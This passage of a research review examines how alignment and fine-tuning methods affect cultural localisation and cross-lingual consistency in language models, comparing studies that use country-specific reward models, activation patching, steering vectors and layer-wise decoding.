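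Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, include controversial topics and train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, among them Chile, Mexico and Israel. Their data come from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people in many countries held with language models and rated. A general reward model serves as the mainstream view. The researchers first drop the pairs on which it agrees with the country's raters. They then weight what remains by

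$$W=\min\left\{1,\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r_g(y_w)-r_g(y_l)}{\beta}\right)\right\},$$

where $r_g$ is the score from the general model, $y_w$ the answer the country's rater preferred and $y_l$ the one they rejected. With $\beta=1$, a pair gets a weight of 0.61 if the general model prefers the rejected answer by half a point, and 0.05 if it does so by three points.

The table shows how often the resulting models predicted which of two answers a country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries. The models in the two columns started from different general models.

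| Training | OpenAssistant (%) | Tülu 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All of the country's ratings | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| Disagreements only | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| All ratings, weighted | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Disagreements only, weighted | 62.7 | 61.4 |

The full method hardly beats ordinary training on the country's ratings, and with Tülu 3, the larger and newer model, it does slightly worse. Training only on disagreements, without weights, does worse than chance, presumably because the model learns to reverse the mainstream judgment everywhere. Oh and colleagues report a larger gain on survey questions, where the match with public opinion rose from 83.0 to 89.7 on average. But the average covers four countries that they chose partly because the method had already done well there, and in Australia the match got slightly worse.

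The weighting also involves a judgment about culture, because the formula shrinks strong disagreements with the mainstream whether they are careless ratings or the points on which a country differs most. All the ratings are in English, so Chileans and Mexicans who don't use English have no say in the models meant to represent them.

### Questions with no answer that is correct for everyone

Methods that rely only on a model's own answers can transfer knowledge from one language to others, but they can't determine whose customs an answer should describe. On a neutral question about breakfast, voting selects the most widespread default, an English reference selects the English default, and DCO shifts answers toward whatever the model is most confident about in the most heavily weighted languages. All three could improve consistency while making the answer worse for a Mexican user.

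If the training prompts stated a nationality, cultural questions would have good answers, which a model may know better in Spanish than in Korean. CALM and DCO improved accuracy on factual questions, which is a reason to try both methods with such prompts, although neither study did.

People can supply knowledge that the model lacks in every language, such as a custom that rarely appears in text. They can also show that a question divides the people of a country. But their ratings are expensive, and CARE's nine main raters cannot represent three cultures on every question. Separate reward models make the choice of country explicit, which suits a user who has named a country. None of the human-preference studies tests whether a model trained this way gives that user the same answer in every language, so a developer would still need a measure such as $\kappa_S$ alongside the ratings.

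Even perfect ratings from every country would not determine which country's answer a model should give an anonymous user. But if raters saw and preferred responses that asked where the user lives or gave several answers, training on their ratings could teach the model to recognise questions whose answers depend on the country and respond in one of those ways.

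## Whether local answers are erased or suppressed

A model that no longer gives the Greek answer to a question in Greek may have lost that answer, or may retain it without using it. Developers need to know which, because a better prompt can bring back an answer that training has only suppressed.

### Shared knowledge against localisation

Han and colleagues measured what a model gains and loses when its representations of different languages become more similar. They started from the pre-trained version of Google's Gemma 3 12B and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. The first test was Global MMLU, a set of academic and professional questions whose answers should not depend on the language. The second used BLEnD questions that did not name the country, and counted an answer as correct if it was right for the country paired with the language. They call the change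 in accuracy on the first test "transfer" and the change on the second "localisation".

The table shows the original model's accuracy and the change in points under each of four methods. The simplest method trains the model on 6,000 English prompts and responses and their machine translations. Middle-layer alignment adds a reward for giving translations of the same text similar activations. English steering requires no training and adds a vector to the model's activations that points from the other languages towards English. Cross-lingual optimisation (CLO) is a variant of DPO.

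| Method | Global MMLU | Neutral BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| English steering | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Translated instructions | +0.9 | −0.7 |
| CLO | +1.9 | −3.4 |
| Middle-layer alignment | +2.3 | A smaller loss than CLO's |

Every method improved the transfer of shared knowledge and reduced localisation, but larger gains did not always come with larger losses. Middle-layer alignment gained more transfer than CLO and lost less localisation. For each point of transfer gained, CLO lost about 1.8 points of localisation, and training on translated instructions lost about 0.8.

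CLO is the closest of the four to C-3PO, but its preference pairs teach something different. Each pair contains an English response $y_{\mathrm{en}}$ and its translation $y_l$. The model learns to prefer whichever one matches the language of the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_{\mathrm{en}}\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\rho(y_l\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}\right)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_l\mid x_l)}{\rho(y_{\mathrm{en}}\mid x_l)}\right)\right].$$

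As in DPO, $\rho$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response. CLO averages this loss with an ordinary training loss on the non-English responses. The two responses in a pair have the same content, so the objective does not require the model to give the same custom in every language. The model loses localisation as a side effect, perhaps because all the Greek and Korean responses are translations from English.

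The learning rate may also explain part of CLO's larger loss, since CLO and middle-layer alignment used a rate ten times that of the plain instruction training. C-3PO's rate is one-fiftieth of CLO's, and it trains only small added matrices, while CLO updates every weight. CLO's 3.4-point loss is therefore a poor guide to what C-3PO would lose on the same test.

The researchers also checked which answers replaced the lost ones. About 40% of the BLEnD questions had an American or British answer among the options. All three trained models chose those options more often as training went on, even though the questions were in other languages.

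### Opposite scores for the same answers

Resck and colleagues also take BLEnD questions and remove the country, but they score the answers in the opposite way. Suppose a model receives a neutral question about breakfast in Greek and in Korean, and each country has a different answer:

| Answers in Greek and in Korean | Localisation score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Greek, Korean | 100% | 0% |
| Greek, Greek | 50% | 100% |
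| American, American | 0% | 100% |
| American, Mexican | 0% | 0% |

The first row is the best possible result by Han and colleagues' measure and the worst possible on $\kappa_S$. If training moved a model from the first row to the third, Han and colleagues would see complete cultural erasure, while $\kappa_S$ would rise as far as it can.

Which score is more suitable depends on whether the user has said where they are from. If they haven't, the losses that Han and colleagues report are real, but a user who has stated a nationality could even welcome a drop in this kind of localisation. Part of C-3PO's gains on prompts without a persona may therefore be the same change that Han and colleagues count as damage.

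It is unlikely to be all of them, because of cases like the last row. Gemma 3 missed the local answer on more than half of the neutral questions before any training. Many disagreements between languages must therefore involve at least one answer that is not local, and training can remove some of these without making any answer less local. The share of C-3PO's gains that comes from such cases is unknown, but it would be easy to find out. Resck and colleagues already have the country labels, so they could report how often each language gets its own country's answer before and after training.

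Neither score can show whether the model has lost the knowledge. A model that fails a neutral question in Greek may not know what Greeks eat for breakfast, or it may know but not connect the question with Greece. Han and colleagues therefore examined the model's activations, following a method that Veselovsky and colleagues had tried on a model without consistency training.

### Activation patching

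Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) describes it as a test of whether an internal state is a causal mediator, meaning that it helps to produce the behaviour. The paper uses it to test whether activations from a correct English run can repair a wrong answer in another language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) contrasts patching with methods that only observe activations, which can find information that the model never uses.

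Veselovsky and colleagues used patching to study localisation in Gemma 2 9B. In one example, an English prompt asks for a common name "here" and offers (1) George and (2) Sergey, and the model chooses George. The researchers also run a Russian translation of the prompt, with the options relabelled A and B. They save the last token's activations at one layer of the Russian run, use them to replace the last token's activations at the same layer of the English run, and let the English run finish. They repeat this for every layer.

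The change of labels makes it possible to tell three outcomes apart:

- If the patch is in an early layer, the model still answers 1. The later layers read the English prompt again and overwrite the patch.
- If it is in a late layer, the model answers B. The patch has carried over a finished answer.
- If it is in a middle layer, the model often answers 2. B would mean nothing in the English prompt's numbering, so the patch must have carried something like "the setting is Russian", and the model then worked out the answer itself.

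The third outcome becomes much more likely at layer 23 of 42 and fades at layer 30. The researchers then patched from a prompt that stated the country into the same prompt without that statement, both in the local language. The effect appeared in the same layers and was stronger. Prompt language and a stated country therefore seem to work through much the same mechanism, though language has the weaker effect. If that is right, the two cues conflict in the same few layers when a Mexican user writes a prompt in Korean.

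### Localisation vectors

The same study built steering vectors from prompts with and without a stated country. The table shows the percentage of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were local in each condition. The universal vector is the average of the vectors for the other four countries, so it contains nothing from the country under test.

| Country | No country stated | Universal vector | Country's own vector | Country stated |
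|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 68.4 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
| France | 59.7 | 63.8 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 69.1 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 91.3 |
| United States | 59.9 | 66.4 | 74.3 | 89.5 |

A vector computed from English prompts also worked on prompts in other languages, and one computed only from questions about first names worked on other topics. The names vector raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%. It can hardly contain a list of Turkish and Russian cities, so the model must already have had that knowledge, and the vector only made the model more likely to use it.

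The universal vector is harder to interpret. Every question offered one American option, so the vector might only steer the model away from the American answer. Two results count against this explanation. The researchers saw a similar improvement on questions whose options all came from different cultures. The vector also raised the share of American answers for the United States, which steering away from American answers should have lowered. However, the vector's effect was small for France, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

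### Steering at two layers

Han and colleagues used this kind of localisation vector to look for the answers that their trained models had stopped giving. They also had the English vector, which improves shared knowledge, and they looked for layers where the two would not interfere. The English vector worked best at layer 20 of 48 and the localisation vector at layer 28, where the two directions are also closest to a right angle. (Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too, so the effect on accuracy is the better evidence.) Their combined method, surgical steering, adds each vector at its own layer:

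$$\tilde h_l=h_l+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[l=20]\,v_{\mathrm{en}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{1}[l=28]\,v_{\mathrm{loc}},\qquad \gamma=2.$$

The table shows accuracy for the original model, before any of the training methods.

| Steering | Global MMLU | Neutral BLEnD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| English vector, layer 20 | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| Localisation vector, layer 20 | 58.9 | 48.7 |
| Localisation vector, layer 28 | 59.2 | 55.3 |
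| Both, each at its own layer | 59.4 | 55.4 |

The localisation vector at layer 28 produces nearly all of the gain, and including the English vector as well adds only 0.2 points on each test. The choice of layer matters far more, since the same kind of vector raised the score by 7.6 points at layer 28 and 1.1 at layer 20.

Steering raised accuracy much more in some languages than in others. The layer 28 vector added 12.7 points in Korean but only 2.4 in Arabic, which the researchers pair with Algeria.

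Little of this gain can be explained by the model avoiding a wrong option without knowing the right one. On the 40% of questions that had an American or British option, surgical steering lowered how often the model chose it by at most 4 points, which amounts to at most about 1.6 points across all questions.

### Answers in the middle layers

Resck and colleagues took a different approach and read off the answer that each layer would give if it were the last one. A model normally turns only its final activations into words. The researchers applied that last step to every layer $j$,

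$$p^{(j)}=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,\mathrm{norm}(h_t^{(j)})\big),$$

where $\mathrm{norm}$ is the model's final normalisation and $W$ converts activations into a score for every possible next token. They took the answer letter from each layer and used BLEnD's labels to find the country it came from.

In Llama 3.1 8B, answers from the country paired with the prompt language become much more common around layers 22 to 25 of 32. The same happens at layers 30 to 35 of 46 in Gemma 2 27B and at layers 30 and 31 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B. In all three models, agreement between languages also rises sharply at about these layers.

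Agreement and local answers rise together, even though local answers are supposed to cause disagreement. This is probably because the early layers give nearly random letters. Once the model settles on real answers, more of them match across languages and more of them are local. So a late rise in Korean answers to Korean prompts proves little, since Korean answers might be rising in every language.

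### Slopes and their exceptions

To test whether the prompt language drives the rise in local answers, Resck and colleagues fitted a straight line to the frequency of each country's answers across the layers, separately for each prompt language. If it does, Korean answers, for example, should rise most steeply when the prompt is in Korean. In Llama, the country's own language gave the steepest rise for seven of the eight countries. In Qwen and Gemma, it ranked first or second for six of the eight.

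The researchers sort the exceptions into three patterns:

- Some countries' answers rise more in English than in the country's own language. This happens with Algeria in Llama and Gemma.
- American answers rise more steeply than any others when the prompt is in Arabic, in all three models.
- Some countries' answers rise with another country's language. Algerian answers do so in Greek in Llama and Qwen, and Chinese answers in Indonesian in Gemma.

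Most of these involve Algeria or Arabic. More than twenty countries use Arabic as an official language, so it may be reasonable for a model not to link Arabic with Algeria in particular. The pairing may also partly explain why steering did so little for Arabic in Han and colleagues' test.

Language has a modest effect. Over the full depth of the model, a country's answers rise more in its own language than in the others, by 4.4 percentage points in Llama, 3.2 in Gemma and 1.9 in Qwen. Before training, about 44% of Llama's language pairs disagree. If each of two languages gives its own country's answer 4.4 points more often, that explains about 9 of those 44 points. This estimate is rough because shifts in opposite directions on different questions cancel out in the averages. Qwen is the least consistent of the three models, although its answers adapt to the language the least. On these figures,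 the effect is one cause of inconsistency among several, though Resck and colleagues call it a key driver. Poor command of some languages may well matter more.

Decoding alone cannot show whether local answers are erased or suppressed, because it only observes the model. It shows that local answers appear at a certain depth, but removing whatever produces them might leave the disagreement between languages in place. It can also miss information, since a middle layer may hold the answer in a form that the final step cannot decode. The researchers call for activation patching. They also leave open whether C-3PO erases local answers or suppresses them, that is, whether it changes the representations behind the inconsistency or only the behaviour built on them.

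### Entangled countries

Local answers can be suppressed only if the local knowledge is intact inside the model. *Entangled in Representations* (Yu, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) locates the problem in the representations themselves. It uses patching to read cultural knowledge out of a model and scores how far the representations of less documented cultures are entangled with those of dominant ones. If Algerian food and French food are entangled, the model may have no distinct Algerian answer for a prompt or steering vector to bring out.

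*Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on mythology and reached the opposite conclusion, that the models represent the knowledge internally but fail when turning it into words. The paper attributes the difference to the subject matter and how it was measured, and notes that one model can have both problems. Local detail is probably easier to lose for an everyday custom with no fixed answer than for the name of a god.

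*CulTrace* (Yu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group as the entanglement study, examines how a model's representation of a country changes across layers. It uses a separate decoder, trained for each layer, to describe that layer's activations in a sentence. When Llama 3.1 8B answered an English question about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions mentioned Japanese snacks at layers 10 to 14 and Korean ones from layer 18.

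On BLEnD questions, the right country first appeared at layer 12.8 on average for China and 13.2 for the United States, but only at layer 21.9 for Algeria. These questions were in English and named the country, so the loose link between Arabic and Algeria cannot explain Algeria's later appearance. The model seems to represent Algeria weakly in any language. In Llama, most countries appear several layers before the surge of local answers that Resck and colleagues found. This order would make sense if the model has to identify a country before it can produce that country's answer.

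The decoders are also language models, so some of what they write may come from them rather than from the model being studied. Yu and colleagues found that the decoders' descriptions matched the model's later explanations better than descriptions decoded from science questions did, but they say the method needs further stress tests. The United States was the usual default in a small Gemma model. In Llama, Japan was the most common wrong country for every target, but a decoder biased toward writing "Japan" could produce the same result.

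### What steering recovers

Han and colleagues conclude that alignment suppresses cultural knowledge, because steering recovers some of it, but that part of it is permanently lost. The claim of suppression is well supported. They use the same steering vector for every question, and one vector cannot supply thousands of separate answers, so any new correct answers must come from knowledge in the model's weights.

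However, a model can improve after steering without recovering what it lost in training. The model trained on translated instructions lost 0.7 points on neutral BLEnD, then gained 1.2 from the localisation vector at layer 20. The original model, which had lost nothing, gained 1.1 points from the same treatment, so the trained model is still 0.6 points behind when both are steered. Steering therefore closed only about a fifth of the gap that training opened. Otherwise, it raised both models' scores by supplying a hint about the country.

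The evidence for permanent loss is weaker. Models trained with CLO or middle-layer alignment responded less to steering than the original model did, and Han and colleagues infer that some cultural nuances cannot be recovered. But steering falls short even when the model has the knowledge. When Veselovsky and colleagues steered an unaligned model with a country's own vector, it closed between 25% and 63% of the gap to the score the model reached when a single sentence in the prompt stated the country.

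The vector may also have been applied at the wrong layer. Han and colleagues chose layer 28 from tests on the model trained with translated instructions. CLO and middle-layer alignment pull the languages together most strongly in the deeper layers, including layer 28, so the best layer for models trained with those methods could well be different.

Naming the country in the question would be a more direct test. If a trained model fails on "What do people eat for breakfast?" in Greek but succeeds once the question mentions Greece, training has suppressed the answer. If it fails both times and the original model succeeded, the knowledge is damaged or at least much harder to reach. Briefly retraining the model on a few Greek questions would help distinguish between these two possibilities. If accuracy then returned on other questions, the knowledge had survived.

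C-3PO's knowledge check does name the country, though only in English, so Llama's losses on it are hard to explain as a failure to guess the country. An unknown share of those losses is due to format errors, but the rest are the best evidence of real damage in any of these studies. The soft-consensus version avoided most of the damage, but it is a separate model trained from the same starting point, so its results don't show whether the damaged model could recover its answers.

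The damage to cultural knowledge may depend on which parts of a model the training changes. Yamamoto et al. (2026), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, identified neurons that support cultural knowledge and switched them off. Scores on cultural benchmarks fell by up to 30%, while general language understanding hardly changed. Training on general language tasks also weakened cultural understanding when it updated modules with many of these neurons. C-3PO adds its matrices to all the main modules in each layer, so a simple experiment would be to leave out the modules with the most of these neurons.

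### Less difference between countries

Besides replacing local answers with a shared one, training can make a model treat different countries alike, even when the prompt names them and the training data come from their own people. The published version of the study by Veselovsky and colleagues reports a trade-off between accurate localisation and varied output. Steering reduced variety less than prompting did. In Turkish, the similarity between stories rose from 0.396 to 0.411 with a steering vector and to 0.434 when the prompt stated the country.

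Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, looked for this effect in cultural fine-tuning, which trains a model on survey answers to imitate people from given countries. They trained six models with 4 to 9 billion weights on World Values Survey answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries. The models then answered 31 questions in the role of 80 other respondents per country. Each prompt gave the respondent's country, region, age, sex, education, class and marital status.

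The researchers scored alignment, which is how closely a model's answer matches that of the real person, and diversity, which is how much its answers differ between people from different countries:

$$\mathcal{D}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-S(y_i,y_j)\big],\qquad S(y_i,y_j)=1-\frac{|y_i-y_j|}{k-1}.$$

Here $y_i$ and $y_j$ are the answers for two people from different countries, on a scale with $k$ steps. For questions without an ordered scale, $S$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. The table shows diversity multiplied by 100.

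| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after | Options used per question, before | Options used per question, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 2.48 | 1.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 2.31 | 1.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 2.39 | 1.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 2.64 | 1.19 |
| Real people | 37.9 | | 3.61 | |

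Alignment improved in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, while diversity fell by more than half. After training, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave practically everyone the same answer to each question. Leaving the United States and Australia out of the training data did not prevent this, and diversity fell further in four of the six models.

Some of the collapse occurs because the models always gave their most probable option. Suppose that 55% of people with a certain profile attend religious services every week. A perfectly accurate model would answer "every week" for all of them, and this would be scored as lost variety. This can't be the whole explanation, because the most common answer often differs between countries, and an accurate model would still show those differences. On trust in people of another nationality, nearly all the trained models chose "do not trust very much" every time, although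 53.8% of respondents trusted such people somewhat. Comparing the probabilities of all the options would show how much variety the models had kept.

The human figure of 37.9 is also not quite the right target, because it measures differences between individuals who live in different countries, and people in the same country often disagree too. A model could represent national differences accurately and still score well below 37.9.

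The paper also warns that fine-tuning marginalizes minorities, citing a group of Nigerian respondents whom the models matched worst. The evidence is mixed. Qwen2.5's alignment with the group fell from 51.5 to 37.6, but three of the six models aligned better with it after training on all 14 countries. All six aligned worse only when training left out the United States and Australia.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the model. For every question, they listed the hundred most active neurons in each layer, then combined the lists. Usually, fewer than 10% of the neurons on the original model's combined list were still on it after training. This large change doesn't show that the old knowledge is gone, because neurons that drop off the list remain in the model. The researchers say their analysis doesn't prove causation. A test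 that switches neurons off, like the one by Yamamoto et al., would come closer to doing so.

They trained the models by imitation, with prompts only in English, so it is uncertain whether preference training such as C-3PO also makes answers for different countries more alike. $\kappa_S$ would not detect this effect, because a model that gave Mexicans, Koreans and Greeks the same answer in every language would get a perfect score for all three. The C-3PO experiments already include answers to the same questions for eight nationalities, which is enough to measure how much the answers differ between nationalities before and after training.
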